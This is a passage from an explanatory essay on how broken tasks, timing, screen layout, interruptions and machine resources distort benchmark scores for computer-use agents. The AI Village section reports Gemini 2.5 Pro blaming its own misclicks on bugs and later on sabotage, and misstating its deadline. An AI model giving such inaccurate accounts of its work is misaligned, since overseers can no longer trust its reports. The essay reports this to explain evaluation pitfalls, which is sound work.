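If 10% of tasks are broken (b = 10%), agents that solve 90% and 80% of the working tasks score 81% and 72%. Both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 9, but the better agent is still ahead. The order changes only if the faults lower the better agent's score more than the other's, by a margin larger than the true gap between them.

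The faults in Terminal-Bench affected some agents more than others. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so the repairs helped strong agents most, and the two weakest agents scored slightly lower afterwards. This widened the gaps between scores but mostly kept the ranking in the same order. The order also held because the agents differed widely in ability, and a repair worth a few points will not lift an agent that solves a third of the tasks above one that solves two thirds.

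A correlation of 0.958 still leaves room for movement between neighbours. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of agents and d is the number of places each one moves. With 19 agents and no ties, 0.958 corresponds to a sum of squared moves of 48. Twelve agents moving two places each, while the other seven stay put, would produce it. In the actual results some agents moved by three places, among them Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, which went up.

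Successive versions of an agent usually have similar scores, so a stable overall ranking does little to ensure that a comparison between them is reliable. The risk of error is greatest when the two versions are tested on different versions of the benchmark. If the team behind Opus 4.6 had tested it before and after the repair, it would have measured a 12-point improvement in an unchanged agent. This was the largest of 19 score changes, and chance probably contributed to it, but the average gain was still about 4 points. The Terminal-Bench team later fixed another 19 tasks for version 4.0 and said that agents must be rerun before their scores can be compared with the new ones.

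### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the machine that wasn't broken

People and agents can also blame the environment for the agent's own mistakes. The best-documented example comes from the AI Village, a project by the organisation AI Digest. Since April 2025, the project has given language models their own Linux computers, internet access, a shared chat and open-ended goals. The models pursue these goals for weeks while the public watches.

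In mid-2025 the agents competed to sell merchandise online. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made slow progress and later wrote an account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, to which the project's staff added corrections. Gemini described a "Publish" button that did not respond, a drawing program that opened whenever it tried to continue and a home directory it could no longer reach. It also published an appeal for help from a "trapped AI". The staff concluded that most of the bugs it reported were its own mistakes. It had clicked in the wrong places and filled in fields incorrectly, then blamed the system.

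An agent can easily make this error in good faith. It has a record of what it meant to click, but it can judge where the click landed only from what happens on the screen. If it aims at "Publish" but hits a drawing program's icon, the program opens, and to the agent the button looks faulty. An agent on a machine that splits its double-clicks would correctly write much the same complaint, so a tester can't tell from the text of the complaint whether the agent or the machine is at fault.

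Gemini's account was also unreliable on simpler matters. It wrote that it had only a day left when it hurried to put its T-shirt on sale, but according to the staff's records, it uploaded the shirt five days before the end. However, the staff confirmed that the harness's terminal tool had been faulty at one point.

An agent's memory can prolong such a mistake. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that Gemini's long-term memory contained notes about repeated interface errors, so it expected its next misclick to be a system bug too. It spent most of two weeks failing to list a product. Tekofsky, who helps run the project, notes that the Village has only one copy of each model, so nobody knows whether a fresh copy would have behaved the same way.

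Other agents picked up the belief and began to doubt their own computers. If agents have been reading each other's messages, agreement among several of them is therefore not much better evidence than a report from one agent. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Kozobarich and Horwitz, two regular viewers with no formal role in the project, counted 26 "bugs" that the agents had documented in one week under Gemini's lead. Another time, the project's director told the agents that their problems were mostly user error. The newer Gemini 3 Pro did not accept this and sensibly asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs, but the volunteer could not.

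AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone from attributing its computer problems to bugs to attributing them to sabotage by an adversary. It recorded 58 "systemic hostile attacks" in a single week and also claimed that someone had blocked its network connection. On 22 June, the staff asked all the other agents to help.

The other agents suggested two ordinary checks. The first, fetching a web address with the command-line program curl, succeeded. The second, a simulated software installation, found every package it needed and reported no network errors. Gemini had also pointed to a list of connections that its firewall had blocked, but these were incoming connections of a kind that firewalls routinely refuse. Gemini accepted the results and withdrew its claim. A language model wrote this account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes.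 AI Village's own report, *Saving Gemini*, agrees on the main points and states that Gemini changed its mind nine minutes after the intervention began.

The checks disproved the claim about the network but could not have shown whether the mouse worked. That would need a separate check, such as having a person click the same button on the same machine. The rescue also created a small environment fault. Several agents typed into Gemini's terminal at once by remote control, and what was presumably the command mkdir came out as "2kdir". Someone who saw only that screen might well have suspected a broken keyboard or an intruder.

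An agent's complaint can give testers a reason to inspect the machine, but it doesn't establish that the machine is faulty. The Village's staff might have missed the real fault in the terminal tool if they had ignored every complaint, but they would have spent weeks repairing a working computer if they had believed them all. A week after the intervention, Gemini's memory still contained the correction about the adversary. Gemini had resumed pursuing the project's goals, no more successfully than before, and AI Village reported that the agent was again describing its own misclicks as bugs.

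## Experiments on timing

The case reports do not establish how much of a score depends on timing. In 2026, several research groups measured this by testing the same agents on screens that paused until the agent acted and on screens that kept changing.

### Why the interface usually waits

Most harnesses take a new screenshot only after the model has replied and they have carried out its action. The test machine keeps running in the meantime, but a document or settings window normally looks the same a minute later, so a slow reply usually makes no difference. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, list nine benchmarks that use live software in this way, including OSWorld. Only one of them can fail an agent for acting too late, through an optional time limit.

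This arrangement gives a slow model the same chance as a fast one to choose the right action, and a busy server doesn't lower either one's score. The drawback is that ordinary software doesn't always wait. Notifications disappear, login codes expire, and a banner that loads late can push a button down the page just as someone clicks it.

An agent that works in turns may not see such an event. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, report that agents usually receive a screenshot every three to five seconds and no sound. They built 100 browser tasks around changing or spoken content and added software that captures images and sound between screenshots. With this software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 82 tasks, up from 38. The software also changed the layout of the model's prompt. In a control run, the new layout alone raised the score by 19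 points, which leaves about 25 points for the extra images and sound.

### How long agents take

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang made the first detailed measurements in *OSWorld-Human* (2025), timing the Agent S2 harness with GPT-4.1 on 37 OSWorld tasks. The agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which takes a typical user less than 30 seconds. Model calls for planning and for checking the previous step took up between 75% and 94% of the time. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones because each prompt contained the history of all previous steps.

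Agents have since become faster, though the available figures measure slightly different things. Chen and Wang timed the successor harness, Agent S3, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) recorded how long each model call took while Claude models worked in a web browser.

| Agent | Measurement | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with GPT-4.1 (2025) | One 50-step task, time per step | at least 48 s |
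| Agent S3 with Qwen3.8-27B (2026) | Average turn, all model calls | about 27 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) | Median call | 14.1 s |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Median call | 8.4 s |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | Median call | 6.3 s |

These times depend on the harness as well as the model. Chen and Wang also ran Qwen3.8-27B in their own harness, Chronotope, which cut the response time by 85.5% compared with Agent S3. The model produced each token (a short piece of text) slightly more slowly in Chronotope, but it had to write far fewer of them. With an eight-second deadline, the model succeeded every time in Chronotope and never in Agent S3. With sixteen seconds, its success rate was still 100% in Chronotope and rose to 88% in Agent S3.

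### Four events and four failures

A total response time doesn't show where a response went wrong. Chen and Wang therefore divide it into four events:

- **Environment change (E):** something relevant to the task changes.
- **Observation (O):** a view of the screen becomes available to the harness.
- **Decision (D):** the harness commits to an action and can no longer alter it.
- **Action receipt (A):** the application receives the action.

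An action can become wrong at several points along the way, and each kind of failure needs a different repair:

| Failure | What happens | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | The evidence disappears before the agent observes it | Keep watching while the model thinks |
| Stale | The agent uses an old observation although a newer one is available before D | Let new observations change the pending action |
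| Invalidated | The action is right at D but wrong by A | Deliver the action sooner after D |
| Late | The action arrives after the opportunity has closed | Respond faster |

In two of Chen and Wang's runs, an agent had to click a notification before it disappeared. Both clicks arrived 400 milliseconds after the observation, and both failed. In one run, the notification disappeared after the agent decided to click but before the click arrived, so faster delivery might have let the click succeed. In the other, the notification disappeared before the agent decided to click, but the latest screenshot still showed it, so faster delivery alone would not have helped.

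The categories can overlap. When a notification vanishes between D and A, the click is both invalidated and late in the ordinary sense. The categories are more useful for choosing what to repair than for counting failures.

### Paused, Replay and Live

Chen and Wang built five small tasks in which one thing changes while the agent is responding:

- In Disappearing Notification, the agent must click a button before it goes away.
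- In Moving Balloon, it must click a balloon that drifts across the screen.
- In Expiring Authenticator Code, it must type a four-digit code that may be replaced.
- In Displaced Button, a banner appears and pushes the target down the page.
- In Reversing Trading Signal, the correct order can switch from buy to sell.

They ran the tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task stands still until the agent has acted. In Live, it keeps moving, and an action counts only if it is still right when the application receives it. Replay lies between the two: the agent gets the same changing screenshots as in Live, at the same times, but an action that was right for the first screenshot still counts. (This condition has nothing to do with a replay agent, a script that repeats recorded actions.)

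If an agent does worse in Replay than in Paused, the changing pictures must be confusing it. If it does worse in Live than in Replay, it is because the task moved on before the action arrived. Each experiment used 100 random seeds, which set the details of each trial and had not been used in development. Agents had to pass a check in Paused before entering the timing experiments, so a failure in Live could not simply mean that the agent was unable to do the task.

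On Disappearing Notification, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial. It picked the right button each time, but it took 5.3 seconds to respond, and the notification disappeared after 4.

In Moving Balloon, success again fell from 100% in Paused and Replay to 0% in Live, even though the click met its deadline. The balloon was moving at 8 pixels per second, so after a response of about five seconds it would have been about 40 pixels from where the agent had seen it. Success in Reversing Trading Signal also fell from 100% to 0%, because the signal reversed after two seconds and the agent sent the order that had been right before the reversal.

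### A newer screenshot at the same response time

To find out why the balloon clicks missed, Chen and Wang changed only which screenshot supplied the click position, keeping the model call and the times of decision and receipt the same. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, clicks aimed with the first screenshot always missed, while those aimed with the latest screenshot before the decision always hit. The response time was identical, so the age of the position must have caused the difference.

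Comparing a fast agent with a slow one would not have shown this, because such agents usually differ in more than speed. Li and Shi's comparison of two xAI models has this problem. Grok-4 needed 80 to 180 seconds per call and often ran out of time. With the added observation software, it completed 25 of the 100 tasks, while a faster variant, Grok-4-fast-reasoning, completed 47. Li and Shi attribute the 22-point difference to lower latency, but the variant is a different model, and some of the gain could come from better choices.

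*Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied response speed while keeping the model the same. Agents saw a prompt that asked for one of three keys and vanished after 650 milliseconds. With the normal loop, the model had a median response time of 567 milliseconds and succeeded in 21 of 42 trials. When it instead prepared a response to each possible prompt while the screen was quiet, and then needed only a short call to pick one, it succeeded in 33 of 42 (p = 0.0018). Preparing an action was not enough by itself, since an agent that pressed keys without looking at the prompt never succeeded, and neither did one that predicted two steps ahead but still had to write a full reply after the prompt appeared.

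Looking again can also be harmful if it takes too long. Chen and Wang compared three ways for Qwen3.8-27B to handle a change that occurs during its response: keep the original action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or update only the click position or the code. The numbers are successes in 100 trials.

| Change on the screen | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 1 pixel/s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
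| Balloon moves at 2 pixels/s | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moves at 4 pixels/s | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps 96 pixels once | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

A click misses the balloon's centre by roughly the balloon's speed multiplied by the age of the screenshot:

miss distance = v × (t_receipt − t_screenshot)

In a five-second response, the balloon drifts 10 pixels at 2 pixels per second and 20 pixels at 4. The click hit at the lower speed and missed at the higher one, so the edge of the balloon presumably lay between those distances. Restarting more than doubled the total time, so the second call took longer than the first. Its screenshot was therefore even older when the click arrived, which was apparently enough to turn a hit into a miss at 2 pixels per second. Restarting worked when the balloon jumped once and then stayed put.

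These results of 0 and 100 come from tiny tasks built to be sensitive to time, most needing a single action. They show that timing alone can decide a result, but not how often it does so in ordinary office work. The updates were also specific to each task, since the software was already set up to track a balloon or read a code. With a second model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating raised success at 8 pixels per second from 0% to only 69%. Updating the click position could not fix the trading task, because the agent had to choose a different action.

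### When a fact changes during a task

A fact can also go out of date without anything moving on the screen. In a clinic-booking task by Kadu and colleagues, the agent reads where a vaccination session will take place. Once the agent starts filling in a booking form, the portal moves the session to another clinic without any notice. The original page shows the correct location, but the agent has to go back to see it.

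The agent's own request triggers the change, so slow and fast agents meet it at the same stage of the task, and a faster server would not help either. The failure resembles a stale decision, except that the newer fact is on another page, not in the latest screenshot.

In an early experiment, Claude Opus 5 attempted each of ten bookings twice, once with nothing extra on the final review page and once with the session's current location shown there. It got 0 of 10 right without the location and 10 of 10 right with it. Kadu and colleagues treat this result only as a reason for further tests, because the experiment did not meet one of the conditions they had set in advance for claiming an effect. The surviving records also confirm only the choice of clinic, not every other requirement of the booking.

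They then ran a stricter version with 16 new bookings and three review pages. Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 with nothing extra, 2 of 16 with a reminder and a link to the original page, and 15 of 16 with the same reminder and link plus the current location. When the page offered only the reminder and link, Opus 5 followed the link in 1 of 16 runs. Thirteen bookings succeeded with the location but not with the reminder and link alone, and none did the reverse. If the two pages worked equally well, the chance of so one-sided a split would be

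2 × (1/2)^13 ≈ 0.00024

or 0.003 after a correction for the 12 comparisons in the study.

In a similar task, the agent had to approve insurance claims while the policy limit changed. Opus 5 succeeded in all 10 runs whether or not the review page showed the limit again, because it looked up the policy a second time in every run without the display. Claude Sonnet 5 looked it up again in only 1 of 10 such runs, and its successes rose from 1 to 9 when the page showed the current limit. That gain was significant before the correction (p = 0.008) but not after it (p = 0.08). Opus 5 may have checked again in this task but not in the clinic task because the insurance instructions mention the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions have no similar hint.

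Every main comparison included the change, so the experiments measure the effect of displaying the new fact, not the effect of the change itself. The same agent would score 0 out of 16 on a booking portal without a short notice on the review page and 15 out of 16 on an otherwise identical portal with the notice. If a software update added that notice between two tests, the agent would appear to have learned to check its facts.

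Tests with mid-task events can also go wrong in more ways. In one of Kadu and colleagues' early experiments, the planned change never happened in 3 of 12 runs. In another run, the scoring treated the provider's usage-limit message as the model's decision and recorded a failure. The team found 11 such defects, 7 of which had already affected runs with a recorded verdict on a model.

### A faster server and an unchanged model

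*Gaia2*, a benchmark that Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) built around a simulated phone, provides the clearest measurement of how much waiting for a model's replies lowers its score. Its agents call app functions instead of clicking on a screen, but some of its tasks have deadlines, such as ordering a cab if nobody has answered a message after three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran these tasks once with the clock running while the model wrote, and once as if every reply were instant. With instant replies, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 8.1% to 26.7% and that of GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, which reversed the ranking of the two models.

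A change of server can have a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose that a computer-use test has 100 tasks. In 80 of them the interface waits, and in the other 20 the agent must click a notification that lasts 4 seconds. The agent chooses correctly in 90% of both groups. Its response time is

T = t₀ + n / r

where t₀ is the time for the screenshot, network and click, n is the number of tokens the model writes, and r is the number it writes per second. Let t₀ be 1 second and n be 150. All these figures are invented.

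On a server that produces 35 tokens per second, T is 5.3 seconds, so every click on a notification comes too late and the agent scores 0.9 × 80 = 72. On a server that produces 75 tokens per second, T is 3 seconds. If each notification appears just as the harness takes a screenshot, the agent makes the same choices as on the slower server but gains another 0.9 × 20 = 18 points and scores 90.

Notifications rarely arrive at such a convenient moment. If one appears at random while the agent is busy with an earlier turn, it must first wait for the next screenshot, which takes anything from 0 to T seconds. The click then needs another T seconds. For a notification that lasts w seconds, the chance of clicking in time is

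P = (w − T) / T, for T between w/2 and w

The chance is 0 for slower responses and 1 for faster ones. With w = 4 and T = 3, the chance is one in three and the score is 72 + 18/3 = 78. Doubling the server's speed to 150 tokens per second lowers T to 2 seconds and raises the score to 90. If heavier afternoon traffic instead raised T from 3 to 3.3 seconds, the score would drop to about 76. A team that tested the old version of its agent in the afternoon and the new one at night could easily mistake this two-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

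As with double-clicks, the effect depends on the share of tasks affected. If only one task in 100 had a deadline, the choice of server could change the score by at most one point. But many tests also set an overall time limit for each task, and in those tests a slow server could lower the score even when nothing on the screen moves.

### When speed belongs in the score

Speed is part of the ability being tested if the agent will face deadlines in use and the delay comes from the agent itself. On *Gaia2*'s ordinary multi-step tasks, more reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 31.9% at the minimal setting to 52.7% at low and 69.2% at high. On the tasks with deadlines, its score fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0% across the same three settings. A test that stopped the clock would hide this drop from someone choosing a setting for time-critical work. The same applies to rechecking a fact before acting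 on it, as Opus 5 did with the insurance policies.

Delay is a confound when it comes from something unrelated to the agents that differs between tests, such as server load, distance to the data centre or a rented graphics card. *Gaia2* partly separates this delay from the agent's own. Its simulation pauses while the model replies, then moves its clock forward by the time the reply took. Froger and colleagues use this method to keep outages and rate limits from distorting the scores. Ordinary differences in server speed presumably still affect them.

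Which delays to remove depends on who will use the result. A developer comparing two versions of a model should serve both at the same speed. A company buying an agent as an online service will depend on the provider's servers, so it should test on them during its staff's working hours and count the delays. A safety team has reason to test with the clock stopped as well, since replies that come two seconds too late may arrive in time on faster hardware.

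## Experiments on screen layout, interruptions and machine resources

Even when the screen stays still until the agent acts, two tests can differ in the wallpaper, the open windows or the machine's memory. Researchers have varied each of these while keeping the agent the same. Some changes made no measurable difference, and others eliminated nearly all of an agent's successes.

### A new cursor, dock and icon theme

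Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested whether decoration matters on OSWorld. Each agent attempted every task three times on the standard desktop. For the comparison, the team kept the first of those runs and added one run on each of two altered desktops:

| Property | Standard | Altered desktop 1 | Altered desktop 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
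| Wallpaper | Jammy Jellyfish | Jammy Jellyfish | Optical Fibers |
| Cursor size | 24 pixels | 48 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Dock position | Left | Bottom | Right |
| Icon theme | Yaru | Adwaita | Humanity |
| Time zone | Los Angeles | Tokyo | London |

The applications work the same way on all three desktops. Of the differences between the desktops, the time zone is the hardest to call cosmetic, because a task that mentions "tomorrow" can have a different answer in Tokyo than in Los Angeles.

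| Agent | Average success, standard | Average success, mixed | Solved 3 of 3, standard | Solved 3 of 3, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Claude's loss was statistically significant under McNemar's test, which compares the same tasks in both conditions. The changes for GPT-5 and Kimi were not.

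The mixed condition understates the effect of the altered desktops, since one run in three took place on the standard one. If that run was typical, Claude's average on the two altered desktops alone was

(3 × 67.5 − 70.2) / 2 ≈ 66.2%

so the drop was about 4 points rather than 2.7. The experiment cannot show which change caused it, because the cursor, dock, icons and time zone all changed together. OpenAI thought that moving the dock to the right had helped its own agent slightly, but here that move came with four others.

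The share of tasks an agent solves three times out of three can fall even if its average success rate stays the same. Suppose an agent always solves task A and never task B on one desktop, and does the reverse on another. It averages 50% on each desktop, but a user who switches between them can't rely on it for either task.

Results vary even when nobody changes the desktop. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also ran three smaller models with settings that should make a model give the same answer to the same input. One of them, OpenCUA, had an average success rate of 25.9% over three runs but solved only 18.0% of tasks in all three. The two figures would have been equal if the model and the machine had behaved identically in every run. Either the input varied, perhaps because a live web page changed or the harness took a screenshot at a different moment, or the model was less repeatable than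 intended.

Decoration mattered less than the wording of the tasks, at least for GPT-5. Rewriting the instructions to match what the evaluators check raised GPT-5's average by 10.5 points. It raised Claude's by only 2.9, about as much as Claude lost in the mixed condition.

### Eight versions of six simple apps

Results vary much more when the applications themselves look different. In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) built six applications (a calendar, a messenger, a map, a to-do list, a code editor and a shop) whose colours, fonts and text a tester can change in a settings file. They gave seven agents 15 short tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list, and ran more than 10,000 trials.

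Each agent was tested on eight versions of the apps. Five were the default, a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read script font and a German translation. The other three had long, misleading or adversarial descriptions, such as a banner stating that the task was already complete.

The success rate of Kimi-VL-A3B, a much smaller model than the Kimi in the OSWorld study, ranged from 63% in one version to 4% in another. These figures exclude tasks the agent never solved in any version. With all 15 tasks included, the range is 29% to 2%, which suggests that the agent could solve only about seven of them. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which sees only the screenshot, solved 41% of the tasks in the default version and 5% in the dark theme.

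Stronger models varied less. Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 69% in the dark theme to 82% in German, and GPT-4o from 78% to 84%. Some spread is inevitable when one compares the best of eight results with the worst. If all eight versions were equally hard and each average had a standard error of 2 points (an assumed figure), the highest would still exceed the lowest by an average of

2.85 × 2 ≈ 6 points

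GPT-4o's whole range could therefore be chance.

OpenApps probably produced larger effects than the OSWorld study because it changed the buttons and text that the agents had to use, while the OSWorld study changed only the desktop around the applications. An adversarial banner also gives the agent false information as well as changing the screen's appearance. The widest swings came from small models, and the most quoted range compares extremes after leaving out the unsolved tasks. Moving the dock would probably have an effect closer to Claude's 4 points than to Kimi-VL's 59.

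It is hard to guess in advance which way a change will push a score. Misleading descriptions lowered UI-TARS from 41% to 23% but raised Qwen2.5-VL from 8% to 23%. Two changes can also interact, as they did when Ullrich and colleagues ran UI-TARS at several screen resolutions:

| Screen resolution | Default theme | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 69% | 6% |
| 1280 × 720 | 63% | 61% |
| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

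The dark theme lowered the score by 63 points at 1920 × 1080 but made almost no difference at 1280 × 720, so testing it only at the lower resolution would have missed the effect.

*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a study of phone agents, notes that most robustness research uses artificial or temporary changes and neglects the lasting settings that users choose. These settings are more likely to confound a comparison between two tests. A notification may spoil a few runs in either test, but a dark theme switched on between the tests affects every run in the second.

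### How keystrokes reach the wrong window

A mouse click normally goes to the window at the clicked position. Because a keystroke has no screen position, it goes to the window that has focus, which passes it to the active field.

If a dialog takes focus while the model is deciding what to type, as in the earlier "Open report" example, the text goes to the dialog instead. The dialog may ignore the letters of a file name, but the Enter that follows activates its default button, which might restart the machine.

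The same thing can happen without a dialog. A slow-starting application may come to the front just as the agent begins typing, or a click that lands slightly outside its target may give the focus to a neighbouring window. If the harness runs a click and typing as one batch, the model gets no screenshot in between and can't detect the miss. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) therefore advises against batching actions when one depends on the visible result of another.

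Some commands avoid the problem by specifying their target. BrowserGym, the browser toolkit behind the OpenApps experiments, has a fill command, which puts text into a specified field, and a keyboard_insert_text command, which puts it wherever the focus is. Agents that work only from screenshots, such as UI-TARS, got the second command but not the first, so a change of focus could disrupt them without affecting an agent that uses fill.

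The risk grows with the time between the screenshot and the typing. If focus changes come at random at an average rate λ, and the agent takes time T to respond, the chance that at least one comes in between is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

If focus changes once every ten minutes on average and the agent takes ten seconds to respond, there is a 1.7% chance each time that focus will change before the agent types. Over 20 rounds of typing, the chance of this happening at least once is 28%, or 63% if each response takes thirty seconds. These rates are invented, and an agent could recover from many such errors, but they show how a slower server could increase focus errors on an otherwise unchanged machine.

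### Nine disturbances on OSWorld

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied nine everyday disturbances, one at a time, to OSWorld's 369 tasks. The results below are for the two strongest existing agents in their study. UI-TARS-72B refers to UI-TARS-72B-DPO.

| Disturbance | How the researchers produced it | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.2% | 22.4% |
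| Pop-up | Drew a box of up to 960 × 540 pixels on the screenshot | 10.3% | 15.5% |
| Resolution change | Shrank the screenshot to half its width and height | 11.7% | 14.3% |
| Marks | Drew 50 red stars on the screenshot | 23.3% | 20.4% |
| Subtitle | Drew a line of text on the screenshot | 22.8% | 19.3% |
| Overlapping windows | Opened an unrelated application at the start | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Accidental click | Clicked a random button at step 3 | 22.5% | 14.4% |
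| Minimised apps | Minimised every window at step 3 | 20.8% | 15.2% |
| Network error | Blocked outside connections | 22.0% | 19.8% |
| Login required | Locked the screen before the start | 10.5% | 9.4% |

With 369 tasks and success rates near 20%, two independent runs of the same agent can easily differ by up to 6 percentage points. For the smaller model, only pop-ups, the resolution change and the locked screen caused a larger drop. The larger model also lost more than 6 points from accidental clicks and minimised apps. It scored slightly lower than the smaller model on the undisturbed desktop but 5 points higher with pop-ups, so a disturbance present in only one of two tests could change which model looks better.

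Overlapping windows cost these two agents 5.0 and 3.4 points, which is within the range of chance for each. But all nine existing models in the study scored lower with a second application open. If the extra window had no effect, the chance of nine changes in the same direction would be

2 × (1/2)^9 = 1/256

This treats the nine results as independent, which is only roughly right because the models attempted the same tasks. Sun and colleagues also saw an agent act in the wrong window.

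Some of the disturbances are less realistic than their names suggest. The pop-up exists only in the image sent to the model, so an agent that sensibly clicks its "OK" button clicks whatever is underneath, and the pop-up remains. Its text also includes a position to click, so the test measures whether the agent follows on-screen instructions as well as whether it gets distracted.

The resolution change, too, alters only the screenshot, while the real screen stays at 1920 × 1080. Unless the harness doubles the model's coordinates, even a perfectly aimed click will miss. In Sun and colleagues' example, the clicks did miss their targets. Part of the 12.5-point loss may therefore come from a coordinate conversion error rather than from the model's aim.

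The locked-screen test also differed between agents, because the prompt for general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro included the computer's password and the prompt for the UI-TARS models did not. With the screen locked, Gemini's success rate fell only from 8.1% to 7.8%, while that of UI-TARS-1.5-7B fell from 24.2% to 10.5%. Gemini had far fewer successes to lose, but knowing the password must have been an advantage.

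Agents often misunderstood what had happened. When the researchers minimised all windows, UI-TARS-1.5-7B concluded that its own previous action had closed the application. In the AI Village, Gemini had made the opposite mistake and attributed the effects of its own clicks to the computer. When an accidental click opened a menu while UI-TARS-1.5-7B was creating a file, the agent started working in that menu and tried to save a file that did not yet exist.

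Sun and colleagues then built an agent with a second model that inspects the screen before the task begins. If this model detects a locked screen or a missing network connection, it requests a repair. The new agent completed 20.2% of the tasks that began with a locked screen, nearly twice as many as UI-TARS-1.5-7B. They had also trained the agent further, but in the example they show, it worked on a machine that someone had already repaired. The gain is therefore stronger evidence for checking the machine before a test than for the agent being better.

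*OSWorld-Noisy*, a test described in *ENVS* (2026), has stricter rules for its interruptions. Its 153 generators open dialogs, push windows aside or imitate a person working in another application. They may not type or click in windows that they didn't open or touch files that the evaluator checks, and the agent must be able to fix any problem they cause in a few actions. Failures therefore can't be attributed to an impossible task. By contrast, a task may be impossible for any agent if the screen is locked and there is no password, or if the task needs the web and there is no network.

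The UI-TARS models solved fewer than a quarter of the tasks even without disturbances. Current agents solve up to 90% and may cope with disturbances quite differently. Sensitivity also depends on how an agent works. In *RealGUINoise* (2026), visual disturbances reduced the success of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use by 6.6% and that of Browser-Use, a browser agent, by 41.4%. Adding the same disturbance to both sides of a comparison keeps the conditions equal but changes the gap between the agents.

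### When the real screen is larger

A new monitor setting can cause the coordinate problem in an ordinary test. Anthropic's service shrinks any screenshot above a certain size before the model sees it. For the Claude 4.6 models, the limits are 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A 1920 × 1080 screenshot has 2.07 million, so the service has to reduce each side by a factor of about

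√(1.15 / 2.07) ≈ 0.745

A button 1,000 pixels from the left edge of the screen is about 745 pixels from the left edge of the shrunken screenshot, so without conversion the click lands 255 pixels too far left. Anthropic calls this kind of mismatch the main cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions and tells developers to shrink the screenshot themselves and convert the coordinates back.

Claude Opus 4.7 accepts up to 3.75 million pixels, so it receives a 1920 × 1080 screenshot at full size. A team that replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.7 at that resolution might see much more accurate clicking, partly because Sonnet 4.6 had worked from a resized screenshot that no longer matched the screen. At 1280 × 720, both models would have received the screenshot at full size, and the comparison would be fairer.

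A checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840 × 2160 screen is about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 picture, and correct scaling does not restore the lost detail.

### Memory, crashes and six extra points

The amount of memory and processing power available can change an agent's score even if the screen stays the same. The best measurement of this effect comes from command-line tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings.

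Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's system treated these amounts as both a guarantee and a hard limit, so it killed any container whose memory use exceeded the recommendation even for a moment. The official leaderboard's system tolerated short peaks.

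The six settings ranged from this strict limit, called 1x, to no limit at all:

| Resources | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1x |
|---|---|---|
| 1x, strict | 5.8% | |
| 3x | 2.1% | Within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Extra memory between 1x and 3x mainly prevented crashes. It hardly improved the score, because most agents whose containers had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution.

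Above 3x, the agent began to solve tasks it could not solve before. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from a crash succeeded, more than 2 points of the gain came from runs that would not have crashed. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages, start programs that use a lot of memory and run demanding tests.

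One task involves fitting a Bayesian network. Some models begin by installing a large set of standard data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory. A strict limit therefore favours agents that work with few resources, while a generous one favours agents that make good use of heavy tools. Both are reasonable things to test, but changing the limit somewhat changes what is being tested.

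The effect depends on the tasks. Anthropic ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, where agents repair faults in existing software, ten times each. Providing five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. The company advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their resources. It also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy hours, but it did not measure this.

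All of these are terminal and coding tasks, so we can't assume the 6 points apply to agents that use a mouse. The crashes probably affect those agents too, because a browser and an office suite also need memory. If the system kills one of these programs to free memory, the agent loses the program's window and perhaps its unsaved work. The benefit of installing heavy packages applies only to agents that can use a shell or write code, as many current computer-use agents can.

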